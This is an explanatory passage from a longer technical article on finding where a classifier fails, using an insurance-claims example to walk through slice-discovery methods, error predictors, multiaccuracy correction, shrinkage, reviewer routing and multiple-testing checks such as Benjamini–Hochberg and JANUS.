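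CB-SLICE scored between 0.78 and 1.00 on precision at 10, compared with 0.41 to 0.86 for Domino on the same classifiers. People or another program must first annotate the training data with concepts, and CB-SLICE's explanations can use only those concepts. If an insurer left out "covers floods separately", it would not get that as an explanation. If the insurer trained a classifier only for this analysis, the explanations would describe that classifier and might not apply to the one that sorts the claims.

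Scores from different studies are hard to compare. On the bird photographs, Domino had a precision at 10 of 1.00 in the GH-ESD tests but between 0.53 and 0.72 in tests by Konforti and colleagues, who used different classifiers and searched a set of images that preserved the link between birds and backgrounds. A high score on a public dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a company's own data.

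### Asking a person which errors belong together

Reviewers can often tell that two errors are of the same kind before they can define that kind. Active slice discovery uses those judgments. Zhang and colleagues (the team that reported GPT-5's two geography errors, not the GH-ESD team) start with a few cases that a person has marked as inside or outside a slice.

1. A small classifier learns from the marked cases to recognize members of the slice.
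2. The program picks an unmarked case, usually the one about which the classifier is least certain.
3. The person says whether the case belongs, and the classifier learns from the answer.
4. The process repeats until the budget for questions runs out.

The output is a classifier that can sort all the remaining cases. A reviewer at the insurance company might start with three or four overrides that seem alike, then answer questions about other claims. The team could then run the classifier on all 20,000 claims, including those nobody has reviewed, to count how many are of this kind.

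Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a public collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. They represented each comment by the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an open language model, and tried to recover slices that the dataset already marked. Some slices were based on identity, such as comments that mention women or Christians, and others on readers' reactions, such as "disagree", "sad" or "likes". The table gives the best results on the "disagree" slice. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts the language model's activity into a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any one comment.

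| Representation | Slice classifier | Best accuracy | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's own | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 of 12,504 |
| Language model's own | Linear classifier | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 of 12,416 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Linear classifier | 83.0% | 1,000 |

The first row stands out most because 250 labels are only 2% of those available. A reviewer spending 20 seconds per question could provide them in less than an hour and a half. But that neural network needed careful tuning, while the linear classifier needed little or none. The table also reports the highest accuracy each method reached on the test data, which a team could not have identified without the test answers.

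Accuracy is hard to interpret here without the size of the slice, which Zhang and colleagues don't give. If 80% of the comments were outside it, a program that always answered "outside" would be 80% accurate. In the claims example, only 5% of claims are of the new policy type, so a classifier that never flagged a claim would be 95% accurate. A claims team should instead measure what share of the slice the classifier finds and what share of the claims it flags belong to the slice.

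Asking about uncertain cases worked better than asking about random cases or a varied selection. The uncertainty here is about whether a comment belongs to the slice. A claims model can be very confident about a claim even when the slice classifier is uncertain whether it belongs, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier warning that a search guided by uncertainty misses confident errors.

Slices defined by readers' reactions were harder to learn than those marked by identity words. The linear classifier needed only a few hundred labels to recognize the identity slices accurately, but it barely improved on the "disagree" and "sad" slices with fewer than 1,000. Comments about Christians tend to share words, while comments that people disagree with can be about anything. The new policy type should be one of the easier slices, since its claims share a policy name and standard phrases. A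 slice such as "claims where the customer seems to be exaggerating" would probably be hard to learn.

This experiment took its answers from the dataset, so it did not test whether people can consistently judge whether two errors are alike. It also did not test whether a model made more errors inside these slices than outside them. The method can help complete a slice once someone suspects it exists, but the first few examples have to come from reading or from one of the searches.

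### When the error signal is an override

In most of these tests, the researchers knew the right answer for every case and had often created the slice themselves. Chung and colleagues flipped labels, and d'Eon and colleagues gave random labels to all 50 images of one kind in a synthetic test. For their benchmark, the GH-ESD team replaced all predictions outside the defined slices with the right answers, which removed every scattered error. Overrides cover only some cases and are sometimes wrong, so a team that works with them should expect worse results.

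Partial coverage can change which slice comes first. Here are SliceLine's scores, again with α = 0.95, for the month in which reviewers checked 2,950 claims:

| Figures used | Ordinary | Handwritten | New policy type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides among reviewed claims, unweighted | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Weighted by inclusion probability | −0.3 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| Weighted and corrected for reviewers' mistakes | −0.5 | 0.5 | 5.2 |

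Without the weights, handwritten claims rank above the blind spot. Adding the weights is enough to correct the order. Correcting the rates for reviewers' mistakes then gives scores that match those from the true error rates to one decimal place.

If reviewers shared the blind spot and caught only 10% of the errors on the new policy type, that type's weighted score before correction would be −0.8, lower than the score for ordinary claims. No search of the overrides would then find the blind spot, and the team would have to start from the blind expert audit described earlier.

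False overrides cause a different problem by scattering apparent errors across the data. The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained one of their X-ray classifiers after flipping 30% of the labels in one group. The classifier then made many errors outside that group as well. Only three of the seven representations gave better precision than leaving the errors ungrouped. With the technical data alone, more than half of the runs found no valid slice. This isn't a direct test of false overrides, because the wrong labels were in the training data, but scattered errors would make a slice hard to isolate in either case.

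Two remedies showed some promise. Precision improved with every representation when the group made up 30% of the test cases instead of 20%, so it may help to review more claims from any area the team suspects. In a preliminary run, grouping only the misclassified cases more than doubled precision for most representations. Konforti and colleagues also think that CB-SLICE did well partly because it groups only errors. A claims team could likewise group only its overrides, after an expert has removed the unjustified ones, and then add the accepted claims back to calculate each group's error rate.

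The methods also need different information from a review decision. Slice Finder, SliceLine and the Spotlight can use 1 for an override and 0 for an acceptance. Domino needs the right category, which an edit supplies but a rejection doesn't. To use Domino, the team can either have someone fill in the right category for the rejected claims or use the same 1 or 0 in place of the category.

A search for high override rates will also return handwritten claims, where low confidence already gives a warning. Chung and colleagues point out that Slice Finder can work with any score for a case, so a team could build in Maurer and Bennette's comparison with the model's confidence by giving each claim

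override (1 or 0) − (1 − confidence)

The average is about 18 percentage points for the new policy type and slightly below zero for the other two kinds, so handwriting drops out of the list.

One strict reviewer can make a whole region look like a blind spot, so the team should include the reviewer as an attribute in the search and check whether the pattern holds for other reviewers. If only one person reviews those claims, the team can't tell from the records whether that person's strictness explains the pattern, so a colleague has to review some of the claims too.

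## Training a second model to predict where errors will occur

A team can also use review decisions to train an error predictor, a second model that estimates how likely the first one is to be wrong on a given case. This doesn't require sorting the errors into named slices. Each reviewed claim becomes a training example. The inputs are the claim, the category the first model chose and its confidence, and the label is 1 if the reviewer overrode the output and 0 if not. The predictor can then score all 20,000 claims that arrive in a month, including those nobody reviews.

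A predictor can combine many weak signs, such as an unusual form version and a long description, that nobody would think to define as a slice. But the team still needs slice descriptions to collect data for retraining. The predictor's scores estimate how often reviewers override the model, so they need the earlier correction for reviewers' mistakes. A score of 22% corresponds to an error rate of about 29%.

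### Agents that learn in a simulator

Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained a predictor of this kind for agents that learn in a simulator and then act in the real world. It signals when the agent should ask a person for help. The simulator leaves something out, so situations that call for different actions look the same to the agent. In their driving example, the agent can't distinguish a road with an ambulance from one without, so any single rule for both roads will be wrong on one of them, however long the agent trains.

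The method assumes that blind spots correlate with features the agent can observe. For example, the agent may have no feature for "ambulance", but ambulances tend to be large and brightly colored. The insurer has to make the same assumption about its records, just as it does when searching for slices.

The method has five steps:

1. An overseer labels some of the agent's actions as acceptable or unacceptable. Because several real situations can look the same to the agent, one state (the situation as the agent sees it) can collect conflicting labels. A single "unacceptable" makes the state a blind spot, while many "acceptable" labels don't prove it safe.
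2. The Dawid–Skene algorithm combines the labels for each state. When the overseer judges the agent's actions directly, the researchers fix the false alarm rate at zero, since a safe state never receives an "unacceptable" label.
3. The program repeats the blind-spot examples until they are as common as the safe ones. Otherwise a predictor could be right almost every time by calling every state safe.
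4. A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote, learns to recognize blind spots. States with more certain labels count for more.
5. The researchers set the threshold for a warning on the 30% of the data they held back before step 3. They choose the cutoff at which the share of states flagged matches the original share of blind spots.

The last step is necessary because repeating examples inflates the scores. The claims team has 157 overrides and 2,793 acceptances, so it would repeat each override about 18 times. A claim with the average 5.3% chance of an override would then score 50%, and a claim of the new policy type, with a 22% chance, would score 83%. The scores still rank the claims correctly, but they are not probabilities of an override.

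### Which feedback the predictor learns from

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two simple video games. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. In the "real" version, some fruit on the right side of the screen is bad, and the agent should avoid it but can't see the difference. In FlappyBird, the agent flies a bird between pipes and should fly low near copper pipes, which it can't distinguish from steel ones.

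The overseers were computer programs. The researchers trained another agent on the real version of each game and used its estimates of how good each action was. A strict overseer accepted only the best action, while a lenient one accepted anything short of a serious mistake. The overseer gave feedback in several ways:

- **Random judgments:** it judged the agent's action in randomly chosen states.
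- **Corrections:** it watched the agent play and stepped in when an action was unacceptable.
- **Demonstrations:** it played the game itself, and every difference from what the agent would have done counted as a possible error.
- **Reviewed demonstrations:** it also judged whether each of those differences mattered.

The table gives results for the lenient overseer. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged states that are blind spots) and recall (the share of blind spots flagged), and its maximum is 1. "Unseen" states are those for which the predictor had no feedback.

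| Feedback | Catcher: F1 on unseen states | FlappyBird: reward | FlappyBird: how often the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random judgments | 0.70 | not reported | not reported |
| Corrections | 0.52 | −125 | 14% |
| Demonstrations | 0.27 | −186 | 23% |
| Reviewed demonstrations | 0.15 | −373 | 5% |
| None, never asks | | −316 | 0% |
| None, always asks | | 13 | 100% |

With corrections, the agent gained 58% of the possible improvement while asking for help only 14% of the time. With reviewed demonstrations, it performed worse than if it had never asked for help, even though their labels were cleaner than those of unreviewed demonstrations. A skilled player stays away from bad fruit and flies low near copper pipes, so its demonstrations contain little information about the dangerous states the agent will enter. Reviewing the demonstrations also removed the false alarms that had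 at least made the agent cautious.

With a strict overseer, random judgments scored 0.99 on unseen states in Catcher, and the other three types scored between 0.45 and 0.48. The source of the feedback therefore mattered more than how clean it was. Unlike actions in a game, a reviewer's decisions don't affect which claims arrive next. But a queue of only low-confidence claims leaves a similar gap, and an audit of randomly chosen claims resembles the random judgments that worked best.

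### Predictors trained on real records

People's decisions are harder to predict than those of a simulated overseer. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used records of 535 programmers at Microsoft who had accepted or rejected about 168,000 suggestions from GitHub Copilot, a tool that proposes code as they type. Their predictor ranked an accepted suggestion above a rejected one 78% of the time. It could have hidden a quarter of all suggestions, and the programmers had rejected about 95% of that quarter, compared with about 78% for a quarter chosen at random. The test used past records, so it doesn't show that programmers would have worked faster.

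Rejections depend partly on factors outside the suggestion. In a smaller study of 21 programmers, the researchers also knew what each person was doing at the time, such as thinking about the code or reading documentation. Adding this information raised the predictor's accuracy from 62% to 84%. A claims predictor may likewise need the reviewer's identity as an input to learn from past decisions. When scoring new claims, though, the team should average its predictions over reviewers so that a claim's score doesn't depend on who opens it.

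Acceptance is also a poor target for improving the model. When Mozannar and colleagues used their predictor to choose between shorter and longer pieces of correct solutions to 164 programming problems, it often ranked a fragment highest. Once the program contained at least one line of the solution, the top choice was in the shortest fifth for more than 60 problems. A programmer is more likely to accept one correct word than a whole function, even though the function is more useful.

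In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model is especially good at predicting its own errors. They trained two open models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict whether Llama would answer exam questions correctly, without seeing its answers. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%, so an error predictor doesn't have to be the model it checks. The researchers then trained a much smaller model on the right and wrong answers of eight models, including its own. It ranked a correct answer from Llama above a wrong one 85% of the time, compared with 58% for Llama's own confidence.

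Xiao and colleagues also moved this predictor from exam questions to trivia. It ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on trivia, but its probabilities were off by an average of 10.5 percentage points instead of 2.3. Adjusting them with 5% of the trivia data reduced the average error to 3.1 points. An insurer that introduces a new form might likewise keep its predictor's ranking for a while but recalculate the probabilities. The result is less reassuring for a new policy, because none of the old records contain its rules. The labels in these experiments also came from a language model that had the correct answers, so they probably had fewer errors than overrides do.

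Some predictors, which researchers call assessors, use only the input, so they can warn of an error before the model answers. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) lists their uses, including refusing a case in advance and passing it to a more suitable model. *PredictaBoard* (2025) pairs 41 language models with 12 assessors each, all based on the text of the question. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), one assessor instead uses ratings of 18 demands that a task makes, which are easier for a person to understand than an embedding. Ignoring the output can make a predictor less accurate. The Copilot predictor's ranking score fell from 78% to 63% without information about the suggestion itself. A claims team should let its predictor see the model's output, because the label "water damage" on a claim that mentions a river suggests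 a possible error.

A predictor with access to the model's internals can look for signs of error there. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes a detector that flagged 200 steps in worked solutions to math problems; 178 of those steps were wrong. Asking the model to recompute the flagged steps corrected at most 11.8% of its errors. Detecting errors was much easier than getting the model to fix them, which is a reason to send flagged cases to a person.

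### Correcting the model with its own residual errors

Like a search for high override rates, an error predictor will also pick out handwritten claims. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, instead train a simple model, the auditor, on the residual: the model's predicted probability minus what happened. If f(x) is the prediction for case x and y(x) is 1 or 0, a model is multiaccurate when

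average of c(x) × (f(x) − y(x)) ≤ α

for every test c in a large collection, where α is the error they tolerate. A test can be a slice, with c(x) equal to 1 inside it and 0 outside.

In the claims example, let f be the confidence and y be 1 when the output is right. On the new policy type, confidence is about 96.4% and accuracy is 70%, so the average residual is 26.4 points. For handwritten claims, it is zero. The new policy type makes up 5% of claims, so its test value is 0.05 × 0.264 = 0.013. With α at 0.02, the model would pass despite its blind spot. A team has to set α based on the smallest slice it cares about.

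The algorithm, Multiaccuracy Boost, needs only the model's predictions and a small set of cases with known answers:

1. Divide the cases by the model's original yes-or-no answer, because false positives and false negatives may have different causes.
2. Fit the auditor to the residuals, both on all cases and within each part. The result is a function h(x) that is large where predictions are too high.
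3. Stop if the average of h(x) × (f(x) − y(x)) is no more than α.
4. Otherwise multiply f(x) by e^(−η × h(x)) where the auditor found the largest residual, with a small step size η, rescale the result to a probability, and repeat with fresh cases.

Kim and colleagues tried this method on a model that classified faces as male or female. They compared it with retraining the network's last two layers on the same audit photographs. Neither method used race labels. The table gives error rates on two sets of photographs. The second set had only 855 photographs for auditing.

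| Group | Original | Multiaccuracy Boost | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, women | 23.1% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| First set, men | 0.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| Second set, dark-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| Second set, men | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.9% |

The correction greatly reduced the worst error rates but raised the lowest ones. Kim and colleagues report that overall error on the first set fell from 5.4% to 4.1%, although their figures for women and men imply a final rate of about 4.9%. They prove a "do-no-harm" guarantee, but it allows a group's error rate to triple, plus a margin. Under this guarantee, the error rate on ordinary claims could rise from 2% to more than 6%. They consider the bound very pessimistic. Retraining did better in this table, but Multiaccuracy Boost gained the advantage as they reduced the number of audit photographs.

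The auditor can also help people describe a blind spot. In its first round on the second set, the three photographs with the highest scores all showed women, and those with the lowest showed men in suits. After one correction, the photographs with the highest scores showed dark-skinned women. A claims team could likewise look for what its highest-scoring claims have in common.

An auditor finds only errors simple enough for it to learn, and a more flexible one may fit chance patterns in a small audit set. MCGrad, the related method from Tax and colleagues at Meta, checks each round of corrections on held-out data and stops when they no longer help. If the first round makes predictions worse, it leaves the original model unchanged. Experiments in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) confirm that such corrections need early stopping.

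### Estimates for small slices

A high score or override rate may depend on very few reviews. Suppose reviewers have overridden 2 of 5 claims from one small town. Its 40% override rate is higher than the 22% on the new policy type, but two overrides could easily be chance. Shrinkage pulls each slice's rate toward the overall rate, and pulls harder when there are fewer reviews:

shrunken rate = (overrides + k × m) / (reviews + k)

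Here m is the overall override rate, and k is a number of imaginary reviews at that rate. With m = 4.7% and k = 20:

| Slice | Overrides | Raw rate | Shrunken rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small town | 2 of 5 | 40% | 12% |
| New policy type | 11 of 50 | 22% | 17% |
| Ordinary claims | 57 of 1,700 | 3.4% | 3.4% |

The new policy type now ranks above the town. In an approach called empirical Bayes, the team estimates k from the slices themselves. If v is the variance of their true rates, after subtracting the variation that chance would produce, then

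k = m × (1 − m) / v − 1

If true rates typically differ from the average by about 4.6 percentage points, k is about 20. If they differ by more, k is smaller and the rates shrink less.

*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) shows both the benefit and the drawback of shrinkage in simulated drug trials. The subgroup with the worst estimate was truly the worst 51% of the time with plain estimates and 63% of the time with one form of shrinkage. Plain estimates also exaggerated how badly the chosen subgroup did, with a bias of 0.29 compared with 0.11 after shrinkage. But in a subgroup where the drug didn't work, shrinkage made it look slightly effective, while the plain estimate was right on average. Shrinkage causes the same problem for the new policy type, lowering its estimated rate from 22% to 17% even though the overrides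 there aren't due to chance.

A better starting estimate reduces this drawback. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) combines each group's direct estimate with one from a regression across groups, and finds the combination more precise than either alone. The claims team could replace m with its error predictor's average score for the slice. If that score were 20% for the new policy type, the shrunken rate would be 21%.

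### Sending reviewers where they will catch most errors

Retraining may take weeks, but a team can use the scores to redirect reviews immediately. The expected number of reviews needed to catch one error is

1 / (error rate × reviewer sensitivity)

With the 70% sensitivity assumed earlier:

| Kind of claim | Error rate | Errors caught per 100 reviews | Reviews per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
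| New policy type | 30% | 21 | 5 |
| Handwritten | 8% | 5.6 | 18 |
| Ordinary | 2% | 1.4 | 71 |

The company's 2,950 reviews currently catch about 101 errors, because only 50 of those reviews go to the new policy type. If the company reviewed all 1,000 claims of that type and a random 2% of ordinary claims (340), and used the other 1,610 reviews on handwritten claims, it would catch about 305 errors with the same number of reviews. False overrides would fall from about 56 to 50.

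Routing can help even if the predictor is far from perfect. If it flagged 1,000 claims, 700 of the new policy type and 300 ordinary, reviewers would still catch one error in every 6.6 reviews. The benefit depends more on who reviews the claims. If reviewers caught 31% of the errors on the new policy type, catching one would take 11 reviews, and if they caught 10%, it would take 33, more than for handwriting. The company should send these claims to someone who knows the policy. It may also want to weigh the cost of each kind of error and the time each review takes, since one wrongly sorted flood claim might cost more than ten wrongly sorted claims for broken windows.

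Ramakrishnan and colleagues make a similar point. Their threshold gives equal weight to a missed blind spot and an unnecessary question, and they suggest lowering it where errors do more harm than questions. Routing doesn't improve the model, however, so the company will have to pay for these reviews every month until retraining works.

### When the predictor has the same gaps as its data

If the company had trained its predictor on the original queue, every example would have been a handwritten claim. A decision tree can't split on a policy type that never varies in its training data, so the predictor would have had no basis for giving the new policy type a high score. Selection can also distort a predictor's scores. The heart models that Schubert and colleagues trained on tested patients tended to rank untested patients in the wrong order.

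Routing can make the gap larger over time. Reviewers open the claims with high scores, and their decisions become the next training data. A kind of claim that starts with a low score doesn't get reviewed, so the new data can't correct the score if it was wrong. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) explains that learning from such records requires some randomness in the decisions that produce them. This is why the reallocation above keeps a random 2% of ordinary claims, even though reviewing them catches few errors.

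When several people choose which cases to check, differences in their choices may help fill gaps in the review records. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one person may select a case that another would skip. For example, if two supervisors use different rules to choose claims for review, the stricter one's records can include claims missing from the other's, but not claims that both skip.

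De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling some gaps with the experts' judgment when the experts decide consistently, but this is risky if they share a blind spot. If reviewers catch only 10% of errors on the new policy type, they override 4.4% of those claims, and a predictor will learn to treat such claims almost like ordinary ones. The reviewers' consistency would then look like evidence that the model is right.

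A second language model may miss errors that users notice. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers, for example by changing a command that deletes inactive users into one that deletes all users. They then asked models to repair the answers with and without a user's comment on the problem. The comments raised the repair rate from 86% to 96% for a larger model and from 43% to 78% for a smaller one.

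The larger model then compared pairs of the smaller model's answers, only one of which fixed the error. It chose the right answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix that error unaided, but 72.2% when it had needed the comment. In real conversations, a stronger judge preferred the answer that addressed the user's complaint in only 34–54% of such pairs. These figures are less certain, because the automatic check of whether an answer addressed the complaint agreed only weakly with a person's judgment. Still, a team that uses a language model to label unreviewed claims may get its least reliable labels on the errors that are hardest for models to fix.

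## Testing whether a suspected blind spot is real

A search through many slices always returns a worst one, even if the model is equally good on all of them. Suppose the claims team searches 200 slices with 50 reviewed claims each, and the true override rate is 5% in every slice. The average slice will have 2.5 overrides, but the worst will usually have seven or eight, for an override rate of about 15%. If the team reviewed another 50 claims from that slice, the override rate for the new claims would probably be around 5%.

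### Testing a single slice

Reviewers overrode 11 of the 50 claims of the new policy type, or 22%. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with such a count. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of reviews and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

which here gives

(0.22 + 0.038 ± 0.121) / 1.077 = 13% to 35%

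After the correction for reviewers' mistakes, this becomes an error rate between about 16% and 49%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gave the earlier range of 12% to 46%, but it works poorly for small counts. If reviewers overrode none of five claims, for example, it would put the true rate at exactly zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the central limit theorem, the approximation behind this formula, with fewer than a few hundred data points.

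The team also wants to know how easily chance could produce 11 overrides. Among the other 2,900 reviewed claims, the override rate was 5%. If the new policy type had the same rate, the probability of 11 or more overrides in 50 claims, called the p-value, would be about 0.00003.

But the team had many chances to find such a slice. With eight tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%, according to Chung and colleagues. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of slices searched, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. For 200 slices, the threshold is 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025, and the new policy type passes easily. The count must include every slice the program compared, not only the ones it listed. Twenty fields with five values each give 4,850 slices with one or two conditions. Searching all of them would lower the threshold to about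 0.00001, and the new policy type would fail.

The small town with 2 overrides in 5 reviews shows why an interval isn't enough after a search. Its Wilson interval runs from 12% to 77%, entirely above 5%. But if there were 200 towns with 5 reviews each, all with a true override rate of 5%, we would expect four or five of them to have at least two overrides.

### Testing many slices at once

Bonferroni is strict because it limits the chance of even one false alarm. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026), a tutorial for medical trials, recommends that standard for confirming a claim about a subgroup. For exploring many candidates, it often favors controlling the false discovery rate, the average share of false findings among those reported. A claims team that will check each slice again before retraining can accept a few false alarms at this stage.

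The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate at a chosen level q:

1. Calculate a p-value for each of the L slices and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with q × 1/L, the second smallest with q × 2/L, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is within its limit. Keep that slice and every slice before it.

Here is an invented result for 200 slices with q = 10%, where the other 196 slices all exceed their limits:

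| Slice | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| New policy type | 0.00003 | 0.0005 |
| Two causes of damage | 0.0012 | 0.0010 |
| Claims over 10 pages | 0.0014 | 0.0015 |
| One repair firm | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |

The procedure keeps the first three slices. The second exceeds its own limit but stays because the third is within its limit. The Bonferroni correction would keep only the first.

Benjamini–Hochberg requires all the p-values at the start. Slice Finder tests slices one at a time and stops when it has found enough, so Chung and colleagues use α-investing instead. The search starts with an allowance for false alarms, uses part of it on each test, and regains some whenever a slice passes its test.

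A permutation test is another way to get a p-value. The program shuffles the overrides among the reviewed claims, changes nothing else, and recalculates the difference between the slice and the rest. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. For the new policy type it would be about 0.00004. The same shuffles can also correct for having searched 200 slices. If the program records the largest difference across all the slices in each shuffle, the team can compare its worst slice with the worst slices that chance produces. This correction also accounts for overlap between slices.

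The third safeguard is a holdout set that the search does not use. If the search yields one candidate slice, the team tests only that slice on the holdout set, at the 5% level instead of 0.025%. *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (2026) notes that splitting the data this way requires no assumptions but makes real effects harder to detect, because each part is smaller. The claims team can avoid splitting by using next month's reviews as the holdout set.

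Fixing a test in advance isn't enough if it runs on the same cases that suggested the blind spot. *EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns each suspected weakness into an executable test and freezes the test before running it. By default, the test runs on the cases that suggested the weakness, and using a separate set is optional. The system corrects for the number of tests, but a pattern that exists only in those cases could still pass.

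### JANUS

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) combines shuffling with a holdout set in a procedure called JANUS. It starts with half of the test cases, called the discovery set, and a fixed list of yes-or-no properties that a case can have, such as "the input is long".

1. For each property, calculate the error rate with the property minus the error rate without it.
2. Make decoys by picking properties at random and shuffling their yes and no labels among the cases. A decoy has the same number of cases on each side as the real property but no real connection to the errors.
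3. For a possible threshold, count the real properties and the decoys whose differences are at least that large, in either direction. The estimated share of false discoveries is

   (number of properties / number of decoys) × decoys that pass / real properties that pass

4. Choose the lowest threshold at which this estimate is at most 10%.
5. Recalculate the difference for each selected property on the holdout set. Confirm the property if both groups have enough cases, the difference has the same direction, and it is at least 10 percentage points.

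For example, suppose 6 of 10 properties and 10 of 200 decoys pass a threshold. The estimate is (10/200) × 10/6 ≈ 8%, so the threshold is acceptable.

Repantis and colleagues tested JANUS on the answers of one language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to three sets of questions. For the first set, a controlled audit, they wrote 160 questions that asked for a code hidden in linked tables, and deliberately made some harder by requiring three lookups instead of one. The other two sets were samples from the public benchmarks MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs, and LongBench v2, which has multiple-choice questions about long documents.

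| | Controlled audit | MuSiQue | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 102 of 160 | 84 of 150 | 56 of 115 |
| Properties tested | 10 | 7 | 41 |
| Properties confirmed | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of a false report, JANUS | 3.3% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| Chance of a false report, Benjamini–Hochberg | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Chance that JANUS confirms a true 15-point difference | 8.7% | 9.7% | 3.8% |

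In the controlled audit, the model wrongly answered 65% of the questions with the long chain of lookups, compared with 7.5% of the others. Five of the six confirmed properties involve this chain, so they are versions of the same finding. The sixth is that the model made fewer errors when the needed rows were near the ends of the tables (22.5% compared with 50%). Repantis and colleagues treat this result as specific to their experiment.

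No property of the public benchmarks passed even the discovery step. SliceLine, which ranks slices by error rate and size, had returned slices with error rates of 55–57% on MuSiQue, where the model's overall rate was 44%, and 85–93% on LongBench v2, where it was 51%. In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, 20 of 34 properties had a difference of at least 10 points in the discovery set, but only one stood out from the decoys. Its difference fell from 36 points in the discovery set to 5 in the holdout set.

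Decoys had no advantage over standard tests. Benjamini–Hochberg with q = 10% selected the same six properties in the controlled audit and none on the benchmarks. To measure false reports, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so that any finding would be false. JANUS then confirmed at least one property more often than Benjamini–Hochberg did, even though both used the same holdout check. The limited number of decoys is part of the reason. If none of 100 decoys passes a threshold, the estimate of false findings is zero, although chance could still produce a difference that large. Using 1,000 decoys on LongBench v2 lowered the rate of false reports from 8.4% to 3.7%.

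A claims team could therefore use Benjamini–Hochberg and keep the holdout check, which reduced that method's false reports from 5–7% to about 1.5%.

### How many reviews it takes

The last row of the table is the main reason for caution about the two benchmarks. In simulations with samples of this size, JANUS rarely confirmed a true difference of 15 points. Its chance of confirming a difference reached 80% only when the difference was about 36 points, or 46 in the LongBench v2 setup, which had fewer cases and more properties. The model could have serious weaknesses on both benchmarks that an audit of this size would miss.

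The same calculation for the insurance company gives the chance of detecting a slice when the override rate elsewhere is 5%. The third column is for a slice the team named before looking at the data, and the fourth is for one of 200 slices searched using the Bonferroni limit. If the model is wrong on 30% of the new policy type's claims, the true override rate for that type is 22.4%.

| True override rate | Reviews in the slice | Named in advance | One of 200 searched |
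|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 38% | 2% |
| 10% | 100 | 55% | 7% |
| 10% | 200 | 86% | 27% |
| 22.4% | 50 | 98% | 71% |
| 22.4% | 100 | over 99% | 97% |

With 50 reviews a month, a search would miss even the new policy type in about three months out of ten, and it would almost never find a slice whose override rate is only twice the normal one. The team can improve its chances by reviewing more claims from small groups, or by testing a short list of slices that people who know the business already suspect. Naming a slice in advance helps so much that the team is more likely to detect the 10% slice with 100 reviews of it than with 200 reviews when it is one of 200 slices being searched.

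These figures count overrides, so they leave out errors that reviewers miss. If reviewers share the blind spot and catch only 10% of the errors it causes, the override rate on the new policy type will be 4.4%, and more reviews by the same people won't reveal the problem.

### Whether people can tell what a slice has in common

A slice found by clustering also needs a description, which can be wrong even when the errors are real. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 computer science students and a model that detects objects in photographs. The study used 60 slices, 20 from each of three methods: Domino, PlaneSpot (which clusters cases on a two-dimensional map) and a random draw from the model's errors. Each student saw 20 photographs from each of 12 slices and described the group on which the model seemed to do badly. Three students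 described each slice, for a total of 180 descriptions.

The researchers then looked for photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than on photographs of the same kind of object in general. They found enough matching photographs to judge 136 descriptions.

| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions |
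|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the descriptions would have led a team to work on a problem that did not exist, at least not at that size.

A slice that looked consistent was no more likely to lead to a correct description. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Johnson and colleagues suspect this happens because the methods look for errors. If a model recognizes 90% of zebras standing near people, a method that returns only the other 10% will make the model appear to fail on all of them.

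The students also disagreed with one another. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and all three descriptions differed for 30%. They were students looking at everyday photographs, so experienced claims reviewers might do better with claims.

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), largely the same team, had tested the methods without people in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. They generated images of simple shapes and trained 100 models to detect squares, mislabeling images with chosen combinations of features so that each model had one to three known blind spots. They counted a blind spot as found if the slices made up mostly of its images together contained at least 80% of those images. They then repeated the test with photographs, lowering the requirement to 50%.

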